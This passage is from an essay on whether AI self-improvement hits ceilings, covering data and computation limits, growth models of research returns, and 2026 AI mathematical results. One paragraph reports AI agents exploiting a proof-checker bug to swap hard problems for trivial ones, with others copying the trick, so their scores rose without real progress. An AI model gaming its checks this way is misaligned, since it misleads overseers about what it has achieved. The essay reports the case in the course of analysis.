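Where information does exist, collecting it can be slow. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 51% of the time. Finding out which, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 27,000 tosses. A more intelligent investigator might think of a better experiment, such as measuring the coin's shape, but would still need data. Genewein and colleagues argue that experiments on living organisms, economies and the weather have to run in real time if simulations are not precise enough. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*,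 adds that an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not has more time to think about each observation, but receives fewer observations for each hour of its own thinking. More thinking about each observation may therefore stop helping at some point.

For other problems, all the information is available, but finding the best answer takes too much calculation. A perfect strategy for chess exists, since one could in principle search every line of play to the end, but that search is far beyond any practical computer. Such limits often matter less than they seem to, because good approximations can take little computation. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had shown that any shorter route would save at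 most 69 units, less than 0.01% of the length. They proved only in May 2004 that Helsgaun's route was the shortest, so a delivery company using it in 2003 would have lost nothing. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that an intractable problem limits a superintelligence in practice only if good approximate solutions are also out of reach. This is true of some problems, such as breaking encryption, where a nearly correct key does not produce a nearly correct message.

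Beliefs about what is intractable can also be wrong. For about 25 years, many researchers relied on the *exponential time hypothesis*, which says that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each on at most three variables, can all hold at once. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the hypothesis. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* quotes Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two computer scientists who proposed it, as expecting no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

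Large problems may remain out of reach even if the range of problems computers can solve grows faster than expected. As a hypothetical example, if solving a problem with n variables took 2^√n steps instead of 2^n, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years for 10,000 variables. The larger question of whether every problem with easily checked answers can also be solved efficiently, known as P versus NP, remains open.

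AI has also proved that some limits are real. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It implies that there is no efficient general method for calculating some easily defined mathematical expressions with arithmetic operations, as Root.cz explains in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. No future system can escape this limit, though it may not need the exact answer.

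Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way, because small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error exceeds one degree. If the initial error is e degrees, the forecast is useful for

H = log₂(1/e) days

An initial error of a thousandth of a degree allows a forecast ten days ahead, a millionth allows twenty days and a trillionth allows forty. Each extra day requires measurements twice as precise. If precision improved tenfold every year, the forecast horizon would lengthen by only 3.3 days a year, so exponential progress in measurement would yield linear progress in prediction. A forecast a full year ahead would need an initial error of about 10^−110 of a degree. Any lower limit on measurement error would limit how far ahead forecasts could reach.

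This calculation assumes a perfect model of the atmosphere and unlimited computing power, so greater intelligence could not extend the forecast horizon without better data. But it could still reduce the need for forecasts, for example by helping engineers build bridges that withstand storms they cannot predict.

### How far above human level the maximum might be

Some sceptics infer from such limits that AI will level off not far above human ability. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's version of this argument, which is that intelligence may have a fundamental upper bound, returns to self-improvement may diminish, and computational complexity may make it hard to become much smarter than people.

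Hutter thinks intelligence may have a maximum. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, perfect play would be easy to learn, and more speed would not improve it. Once minds reach the maximum, they can differ only in speed and in the information available to them. If humans were close to the maximum in the real world, they could understand a society of superintelligent machines by recording it and replaying the recording in slow motion. Hutter doubts that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but cannot rule it out.

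This inference is weak because an upper bound on intelligence may be far above human level, and the general limits on calculation and prediction do not show where it is. Hutter sees no good reason to think humans are near the maximum even for biological minds. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at human level unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because computers can run faster, hold far more in memory and copy everything one system has learned to another. Walsh doubts that human level is a critical threshold beyond which self-improvement takes off, and if human level has no special significance, a plateau there is unlikely too.

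The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is some evidence that there is room to improve on what people have achieved so far. Experts had worked with the hypothesis for decades without settling it, and a simpler refutation appeared a month after the first ones, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The result may owe more to speed and persistence than to a deeper kind of reasoning, but a system can exceed what people can do without one. The room for improvement probably varies a great deal between fields, from none in tic-tac-toe or guessing fair coin tosses to what was evidently a lot in complexity theory.

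But even if intelligence has a maximum, small differences near it could bring an enormous practical advantage. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence, on a scale where perfect play is 1, equals the time t. The program reaches 1 at time 1 without any explosion, but its intelligence becomes infinite at that time if it is measured by 1/(1 − t) instead. The same rescaling earlier turned reliability into tasks per mistake. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a gain of 0.001 makes the program only slightly better. But he also allows that in a society of near-optimal agents, a tiny advantage could decide who survives or holds power, as a split second decides a race.

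The second scale is more useful for long projects. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Raising that reliability to 99.99%, a gain of less than one percentage point, raises the success rate to about 90%. The effect is smaller in real projects to the extent that people can find and correct mistakes. The gains also run out, because a further hundredfold cut in the error rate only raises the success rate from 90% to 99.9%. Continued gains would require ever longer projects.

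Practical differences are even harder to see in the Legg–Hutter score. If the shortest description of an environment takes 1,000 bits, perfect mastery of that environment adds less than 10^−301 to the score. Yet a company or a country might have to compete in that very environment, so an agent with a score close to the maximum could still have something important to gain. A small lead can be decisive in some contests, but never in tic-tac-toe.

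The speed and number of AI systems could also keep rising after the quality of their reasoning had stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if individual systems levelled off near human ability while computing power kept growing, millions of copies might together form a superintelligence. Hutter is less confident because, although ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. It is therefore unclear whether a limit on individual intelligence would also limit the intelligence of a group.

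Outside observers might not be able to tell whether intelligence has a maximum. Hutter considers a simulated world in which the inhabitants and their surroundings all speed up together. The inhabitants would notice no change, except that the world outside would seem to slow down. Humans outside would see them speed up until their activity became incomprehensible, and after that could not observe whether intelligence was still rising. The activity might even look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise.

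### Ceilings that could bind sooner

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, one of which is the limit of intelligence itself. A second is the most intelligence that the available resources can support. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, so a mind that needed the resources of many stars would not exist for a very long time. Three others are the limits of a type of chip, a type of algorithm and the available training data. The last is that a flaw in the first system in the chain stops progress early.

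The data ceiling is the most immediate. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers will exhaust high-quality text this decade. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. A more promising method is to have a model use extra computing power to find better answers than it would normally give, then train its successor on those answers. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way, without learning from human games. Ord is concerned about knowledge that nobody writes down, such as practical skills and the background to particular situations, which game-like practice does not supply.

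AI systems built under the present paradigm might be limited to recombining human concepts, without forming new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this limit the *abstraction barrier*, a hypothesis proposed by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine a present-day model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could work out general relativity without concepts such as calculus or electromagnetism.

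Recent mathematics is evidence against a general barrier. According to Root.cz, many of the November results use a shared framework based on the geometry of tensors, which suggests that AI is producing new mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems. Physics is a harder case because researchers have to test new concepts by experiment.

A starting system may also be unable to recognise its own improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-improvement is stronger when the method for checking results is stronger. It ranks formal proof checkers as the strongest method and a model's unaided judgement of its own work as the weakest. Without outside feedback, language models have mostly failed to correct their own reasoning and have sometimes made their answers worse. The survey covers only published work, so it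 may miss the most advanced methods inside AI companies.

If this pattern holds, self-improvement can go less far in other fields than the spectacular results in mathematics suggest, because computers can check proofs but not, for instance, political judgement. Checkers can also fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. The recorded results improved, but the agents had not become better at mathematics.

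Such ceilings depend on the data, methods and checks available at the start. Ord notes that different intelligence explosions might therefore stop at different levels, possibly well below anything the theory of perfect reasoning would predict.

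## Whether new knowledge runs out

Even a system that reasons perfectly could run out of things to discover. People who expect knowledge to run out may mean that the number of possible ideas is finite, that each new idea takes more work than the last, or that useful ideas will run out while true ones remain. None of these claims implies the others. There are infinitely many prime numbers, for example, but finding a new largest known prime takes more and more computing. There are also infinitely many sums that nobody has done, and nearly all of them are useless.

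The claim that the number of ideas is finite matters least in practice. If an idea has to fit on a 2,000-character page written with 30 symbols, only about 10^2,954 ideas are possible. Limits on how much information can physically be stored would make the number finite for longer texts too. But if every atom in the observable universe had read one page a second since the Big Bang, they would have read only about 10^98 pages. Progress will therefore depend on how fast new ideas get harder to find and how much the remaining ones are worth.

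### Rising difficulty without a ceiling

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation for rising difficulty in 1995. It is known as the *semi-endogenous* growth law, because growth comes from research within the economy but its long-run rate depends on how fast research input grows:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually measure by productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. L is research input, such as the number of researchers, and δ sets how much each one achieves. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1/2, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, each doubling of knowledge cuts the percentage growth from a given research effort to an eighth.

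Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of knowledge, g:

g = δ L^λ / A^β

If research input grows at a constant rate n, the numerator of the fraction grows at the rate λn and the denominator at the rate βg, where g is the growth rate of knowledge. When g is above λn/β, the denominator grows faster and g falls; when g is below λn/β, it rises. Knowledge therefore settles into exponential growth at the rate λn/β. With λ = 1, β = 3 and research input growing by 6% a year, knowledge grows by 2% a year.

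If research input stays fixed, even exponential growth is impossible, as Ord notes. Solving the equation gives

A(t) = (A₀^β + βδL^λ t)^(1/β)

which for large t grows as t^(1/β). The percentage growth rate keeps falling, but A still passes every level. With β = 3, knowledge eventually grows as the cube root of time, so each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before. The table compares the two cases, both starting from growth of 2% a year.

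| Knowledge, relative to the start | Years needed if research input grows 6% a year | Research input by then | Years needed if research input is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35 | 8 times | 117 |
| 4 times | 69 | 64 times | 1,050 |
| 8 times | 104 | 512 times | 8,517 |
| 1,000 times | 345 | 1 billion times | 17 billion |

Rising difficulty alone therefore creates no ceiling, though the last figure is longer than the age of the universe. Growth stays steady only if research input keeps multiplying, which a human population cannot sustain for long but AI systems perhaps could.

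A ceiling does appear if research input shrinks fast enough. If it falls by 1% a year in the same example, knowledge approaches a limit of 1.91 times its starting level, even though plenty of ideas remain undiscovered. The supply of ideas itself would cause a ceiling only if the equation included a damping term, as in logistic growth.

### The historical evidence

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries are not counted as more research. If growth is steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling.

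They found this pattern almost everywhere they looked. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. In farming, yields of the main US crops rose by a steady 1.5% or so a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, according to the summary in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. For new drugs, the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) reports that between 1970 and 2014, research effort rose ninefold while approvals per unit of effort fell to a fifth of their initial level. The appendix also recalculates β for the whole US economy with different wage measures and gets 2.5 and 2.6. The one exception is cotton, where research productivity rose on one of the two measures used.

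β differs too much between technologies for a single value to describe "ideas" in general well. Moore's law is the most famous example of rising difficulty, but its β is surprisingly low, at about 0.2, because the fall in research productivity was spread over an enormous improvement in chips. Each doubling of chip density cut research productivity by about 13%. By the semi-endogenous law, a fixed number of chip researchers would still have improved chips about a thousandfold between 1971 and 2014, compared with about three-million-fold at the pace of Moore's law. For corn, β is between about 4 and 6, so a doubling of yields would cut research productivity by more than 90%.

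Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take from this work an estimate of λ/β for US productivity as a whole of about 0.32. At that value, doubling productivity takes nearly nine times the research input. They think the semi-endogenous law also fits longer history fairly well, including the slowdown in world output growth as population growth fell in the twentieth century. But they acknowledge that good evidence for choosing between theories of growth is hard to get.

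Some of the apparent rise in difficulty may come from changes in who does research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that as the share of US workers in research tripled after 1960, the average ability of researchers fell by about 49%. They infer this from earnings, including the fact that people who leave research had earned less than those who stay. Average ability stops falling once the share of workers in research stops rising, so this effect should not count towards permanent difficulty. Removing it makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which is equivalent to dividing β by 1.85. An estimate of 3 would fall to about 1.6, which still means ideas are getting harder to find.

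A more fundamental objection is that Bloom and colleagues measure productivity rather than ideas, and productivity also depends on whether companies adopt the ideas and whether markets reward them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, used patents as a more direct measure, linking them to US Census Bureau records of all private employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending fell among publicly listed companies but rose among companies as a whole. When a company raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.5% at the start of the period and 4.7% near the end. The link between a company's patents and its productivity did not weaken, but the part of growth that patents do not explain declined.

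Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at turning inventions into output, and cites evidence that less productive companies have gained market share from more productive ones. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) points to another possible cause. It finds that returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, and infers that research results also became obsolete faster. Companies could then profit from research that mostly replaces their rivals' recent inventions, while the economy gains little.

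Patents are an imperfect measure because patent laws and companies' patenting habits change, and many ideas are never patented. Fort and colleagues accept that unpatented ideas might matter more than patented ones and be getting harder to find. Their results are good evidence that inventors are not running out of things to invent, but weaker evidence that each invention is worth as much as before.

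### Endless combinations and a thin tail

Most inventions combine existing things. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) builds a model of growth on this observation, comparing research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties and then crosses the results.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a simple numerical example. 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, and if 1% of pairs produce a viable new idea, researchers gain 49. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, which yield about 61 more, for a total of 210. The next totals are 319, 607 and 1,939. The growth rate falls slightly at first, then rises sharply.

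But researchers have to test all those pairs, and the next round would contain 1.7 million new ones. If they can test only 10,000 per round, they gain 100 ideas each time and growth is linear. Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is limited less by people's ability to generate ideas than by their ability to turn many possible ideas into something usable.

The quality of the combinations matters as well as their number. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) models each combination as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw, and the economy uses the best recipe found so far. After K recipes, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of productivity. The size of the improvement depends on the *tail* of the distribution, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as productivity rises.

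If recipe quality has an exponential tail, each extra unit of quality cuts the share of recipes that reach it by the same factor. The quality of the best recipe then rises only with the logarithm of the number of recipes. If average quality is 1, the best of a thousand recipes scores about 7, the best of a million about 14 and the best of a billion about 21. But N ingredients make 2^N recipes, because each ingredient can be included or left out. The logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so the quality of the best recipe rises in proportion to the number of ingredients researchers have worked through. If that number grows exponentially, so does productivity.

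Other tails give very different results. The middle column below gives Jones's results when the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage each year, and the last column applies the same formulas to the case where a constant number of ingredients is added each year.

| Distribution of recipe quality | Ingredients grow by a constant percentage | Constant number of new ingredients a year |
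|---|---|---|
| Pareto (thick tail) | growth rate keeps rising | exponential |
| Lognormal | growth rate keeps rising | below exponential, above any power of time |
| Exponential | exponential | linear |
| Normal | exponential, at half the rate | square root of time |
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | linear | logarithm of time |
| Quality has a maximum | approaches a ceiling | approaches a ceiling |

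Every row has the same astronomical number of combinations, but the outcomes range from runaway growth to a ceiling, so an endless supply of new ideas does not guarantee endless gains. The last row is an exact form of the claim that useful ideas run out before true ones. That claim clearly holds for some individual purposes. For example, a heat engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can never turn more than half of its heat into work. Once engines approach that limit, further growth has to come from doing something else.

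Jones uses patent counts to judge which tail is realistic, and they fit a thin tail better than a Pareto one. With a thin tail, each new record is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth takes ever more of them. In an older model by the economist Samuel Kortum, researchers test recipes individually and the tail is Pareto. Each record is then a large proportional improvement, so a constant number of patents a year is enough for steady growth. This seemed to fit the facts in 1985, when US inventors received about 40,000 patents, roughly as many as in 1915 and 1950. But by 2019 the US Patent Office was granting 390,000 a year, about half of them to foreign inventors. Changes in patent law account for some of the rise, but the number of patents that strongly influenced later ones also rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

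This model can reconcile much of what Bloom and colleagues found with the results of Fort and colleagues. If each researcher works through the same number of new ingredients every year, and the best recipe's quality grows as N^(1/β), Jones's model becomes the semi-endogenous law, with λ = 1 and a β that depends on how thin the tail is. Each researcher then produces as many patents as before, but for any β above zero, each new patent raises productivity by a smaller percentage, so growth gets harder to sustain. The model does not explain the decline in the part of growth unrelated to patents, so Asterisk may still be right about markets.

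Jones's weakest assumption is that researchers can evaluate every recipe that a new ingredient makes possible. He replies that experts can discard most bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream, without testing them, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. This works where experts can identify bad ideas from experience, with little testing. In drug research, where a promising molecule may fail only after years of trials, Weitzman's limit on processing ideas seems more realistic.

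### Three philosophical positions

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of total scientific effort. He held that nature is inexhaustible, but that reaching each new layer takes more powerful and expensive instruments. Major discoveries therefore arrive at a steady pace if effort grows exponentially, while constant effort makes them rarer without ever stopping them, which is the very slow growth that Ord's equation dA/dt = e^(−A) describes. Rescher's logarithmic rule also matches Jones's exponential tail when researchers test recipes one at a time, so much of the difference between Rescher and Jones is over whether new ingredients multiply the possibilities.

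The best reply to Rescher is that the number of discoveries may be a poor measure of their value. Suppose every tenfold increase in total effort yields three more first-rate discoveries, and each one doubles what people can do. Capability then rises eightfold for ten times the effort, which is close to proportional. So Rescher's law could hold for the number of great discoveries and still allow rapid growth in capability.

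The journalist John Horgan went further in *The End of Science* (1996), arguing that science can make its deepest discoveries only once. In his view, evolution, the structure of DNA, relativity, quantum mechanics and the expansion of the universe are settled, and what remains is detail, application or speculation that no experiment can test. Critics often answer that physicists have thought this before. In 1894 Albert Michelson said that most of the great principles of physics were probably established, eleven years before Einstein's special relativity. Such mistakes do not refute Horgan, because a search that has often been declared finished too early may still have an end, as the mapping of the Earth's coastlines did.

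A stronger reply is that knowing the basic laws is only a small part of knowing what they allow. The rules of chess fit on a page, and players have studied their consequences for centuries. By about 1930, physicists had the equations that govern most of chemistry, yet chemists have kept discovering new drugs and materials since. Even if Horgan is right that we know nearly all the basic laws, we could still keep finding knowledge that raises productivity.

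The physicist David Deutsch defends the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that every physical change is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. If a permitted change stayed out of reach however much people knew, that would itself be a regularity in nature, and so a law. He concludes that problems can be solved, that each solution leads to new problems, and that explanations never run out.

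Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't limit how long a solution takes or how much it costs. In the example with fixed research input, knowledge also grows without end, but it takes 17 billion years to increase a thousandfold. Deutsch could be right that there is no ceiling while Rescher is right about the pace. Explanations could also keep improving forever without becoming more useful.

### What the mathematical results of 2026 add

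In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The exponential time hypothesis was refuted and VP ≠ VNP was proved the same autumn.

A long period without progress is weak evidence that a field has run out of discoveries, since it may only show the limits of the people working in it. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis before a different kind of researcher succeeded. The first version of the proof had 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and a version of 76,000 lines followed five days later. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed both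 versions. Such rapid shortening suggests that much of the original length came from how the proof was found and was not needed for the result.

A burst of famous results does not show that ideas have stopped getting harder to find. Suppose that, in the earlier example with β = 3, research input suddenly rises a thousandfold and stays there. Knowledge nearly quadruples in the first year, which would have taken about a thousand years at the old level of input. It reaches 8.4 times its starting level after ten years, but only 18 times after a century. An observer in the first year would see a sharp acceleration even though β had not changed. Better evidence would come from measuring how much computing successive results of similar importance require, and how fast that amount is rising, if at all.

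The famous conjectures are also unusual research problems. Mathematicians had already stated them precisely and judged them important, and computers can check a proposed proof. The existing list of such problems is finite, so continued progress requires good new questions as well as answers.

Mathematics will not run out of truths, however. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs can be checked mechanically, leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable. Hard problems will not run out either, because no computable formula can use the length of a provable statement to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If such a formula existed, a computer could test whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to the limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical test of provability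 exists.

The results are least informative about the supply of useful ideas. Mathematicians had spent decades working out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, so the proof confirmed many consequences they had already derived. Progress in number theory is also a poor guide to how many good drugs or seed varieties remain to be found.

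## When automated research speeds up, holds steady or slows down

Under the semi-endogenous growth law, technology settles into exponential growth if research input grows at a constant rate set outside the model. Once AI systems do the research, that input depends on the technology. If better software halves the computing power an automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who can then improve the software further.

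### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose the stock of chips stays fixed. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to A, so A replaces L in the semi-endogenous law. With k standing for the constants, the law becomes

dA/dt = kA^λ × A^(1−β) = kA^(1+λ−β)

This is a power law with exponent 1 + λ − β, so the pattern of growth depends on whether λ is larger than β. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the *returns to research*. When growth is steady, r is the number of times the technology doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

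If r is 2, a doubling of cumulative research input doubles software efficiency twice, so four times as many AI researchers work on the next round, and progress accelerates. If r is 1/2, the same doubling of input produces only half a doubling of efficiency, and progress slows. If r is 1, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses assumed values of 0.3 for λ and one month for the first doubling.

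| r | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow a millionfold | Long-run pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.9 years | 116 years | growth keeps slowing |
| 0.8 | 13 months | 34 months | growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 10 months | 20 months | exponential |
| 1.2 | 8.6 months | 14.7 months | infinite after 29 months |
| 3.6 | 5.6 months | 6.8 months | infinite after 7.2 months |

None of the rows has a ceiling. Even at r = 0.4, software eventually passes every level.

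In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use economists' usual term for the exponential case, a "knife-edge". Under the semi-endogenous law, technology's steady growth rate is rn, where n is the growth rate of research input. When technology supplies its own researchers, n equals the growth rate of technology, g. Steady growth then requires g = rg, which is possible only if r is exactly 1. Nothing known links how much research is duplicated to how quickly ideas get harder to find, so r would equal 1 only by coincidence.

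When r is close to 1, growth can look exponential for a long time. In the table, the first thousandfold gain takes 8.6 months at r = 1.2 and 13 months at r = 0.8, although growth ends in a singularity at r = 1.2 and slows forever at r = 0.8.

The knife edge also depends on the fixed stock of chips. If the number of chips grows at a constant rate n, research input grows at the rate n + g, and steady growth requires g = r(n + g). For any r below 1, this has the solution

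g = rn/(1 − r)

When r = 0.8 and the stock of chips grows at rate n, software efficiency grows at 4n. With human researchers whose numbers grew at rate n, it would grow at only 0.8n. Automation therefore makes growth five times as fast, but it doesn't make growth accelerate forever. So when r is below 1, growth slows toward zero only if the hardware stops growing.

### Estimating r

The research organisation Forethought has published two attempts to estimate whether r is above 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the speed of software progress with growth in the number of researchers. That speed varies widely between fields. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models it halved about every 8 months, with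 a plausible range of 5 to 14, and for the video game Dota every 25 days. Eth and Davidson use six months for language models, to allow for improvements made after initial training. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), derives a single estimate in steps. It defines r in terms of research labour alone and holds computing power fixed.

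| Consideration | r after adjustment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision, compared with growth in researchers | 1.4 | Epoch AI's data |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 | A factor of 2, chosen between 1.7 from small experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity |
| Improvements after initial training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds | 4 | Guess |
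| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Guess |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times, 9 and 16 months |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 | Assumes limits ten orders of magnitude away and three orders of progress by 2030 |

Only the starting figure is a direct estimate of returns to research, and it comes from computer vision. The step from 3 to 1.7 uses measured rates, but it assumes that hardware growth explains the whole gap between those rates. The other four steps rest on judgement to varying degrees. The authors treat 1.2 as the median starting value of r and let it range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either way. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives r about a 60% chance of starting above 1. Their simulation then lowers r as software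 approaches an assumed ceiling.

The median is so close to 1 that small changes in the guesses matter. Using the factor of 1.7 for capability instead of 2, and keeping the other steps in proportion, gives a final r of 1.02. Leaving out improvements after initial training gives 0.83, and using 2.5 for capability gives 1.5.

Forethought also estimates r from the efficiency of running models alone, because putting a number on capability is so speculative. This gives an r between 1 and 2, which Forethought takes as a sign that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even on the narrower measure. But this estimate omits the reductions for fixed computing power and fixed hardware scale. Applying the same two reductions as in the table would lower the range to between about 0.4 and 0.8.

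Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for chess programs, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

### Better researchers and more researchers

Using a single number for r assumes that enough weak researchers can substitute for a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks that cannot fully replace one another, and distinguishes two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much AI systems can do per unit of computing power on the tasks they can already perform. *Capability* is the share of tasks they can perform.

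Growth explodes only if the returns to research are above 1 for both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI systems finish their own tasks ever faster and then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. In this model the share of tasks done by people never reaches zero, but growth still explodes if that share shrinks fast enough.

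Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithmic growth rates gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Capability returns are higher, at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate depends on METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work left to people.

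Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges come from noisy historical data. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, and published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The method also assumes that research input and technology have been growing at constant rates. If staff numbers have only recently begun to grow faster, progress has not yet caught up with the extra effort, and the ratio of the two growth rates understates the true returns.

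These conditions would apply if AI took over research, or kept taking over more of it. People still do an important part of the work. Chen and colleagues note that by May 2026 Claude was reportedly writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, but choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the current strength of the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. By their calculation, the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they put the actual figure at about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, and think it has been rising. Engineers' own reports are weak evidence, but the calculation shows how AI can already be speeding up research while the loop is still too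 weak to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

### Loops through other sectors

AI could also improve research in sectors other than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. In this technological feedback loop, better software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In a second, economic loop, better technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

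Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this theory, calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it, then add the strengths of separate loops. Suppose β is 0.5 for software, so the loops need a combined strength above 0.5 for growth to accelerate. If a 1% improvement in software speeds up research by 0.4% through extra AI researchers, that loop is too weak by itself, with an r of 0.8. Now suppose the same improvement also raises economic output by 0.3%, and each 1% of extra output speeds up research by 0.4%. This economic loop adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which brings the total to 0.52, so growth accelerates.

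An estimate of r for software alone can therefore understate the chance of an explosion. Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. In this simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

The six-year figure is hard to interpret as a forecast, because a simulation can reach infinity only if no ceiling stops growth first and, by Ord's theorem, only if the time needed to go around the loop can shrink towards zero. The second condition is a strong assumption for the economic loop, in which companies have to earn money, order equipment and install it before research benefits. Adding sectors also does not remove the knife edge, because exponential growth without outside growth in inputs still requires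 the combined loops to balance diminishing returns exactly.

### Computing power for experiments

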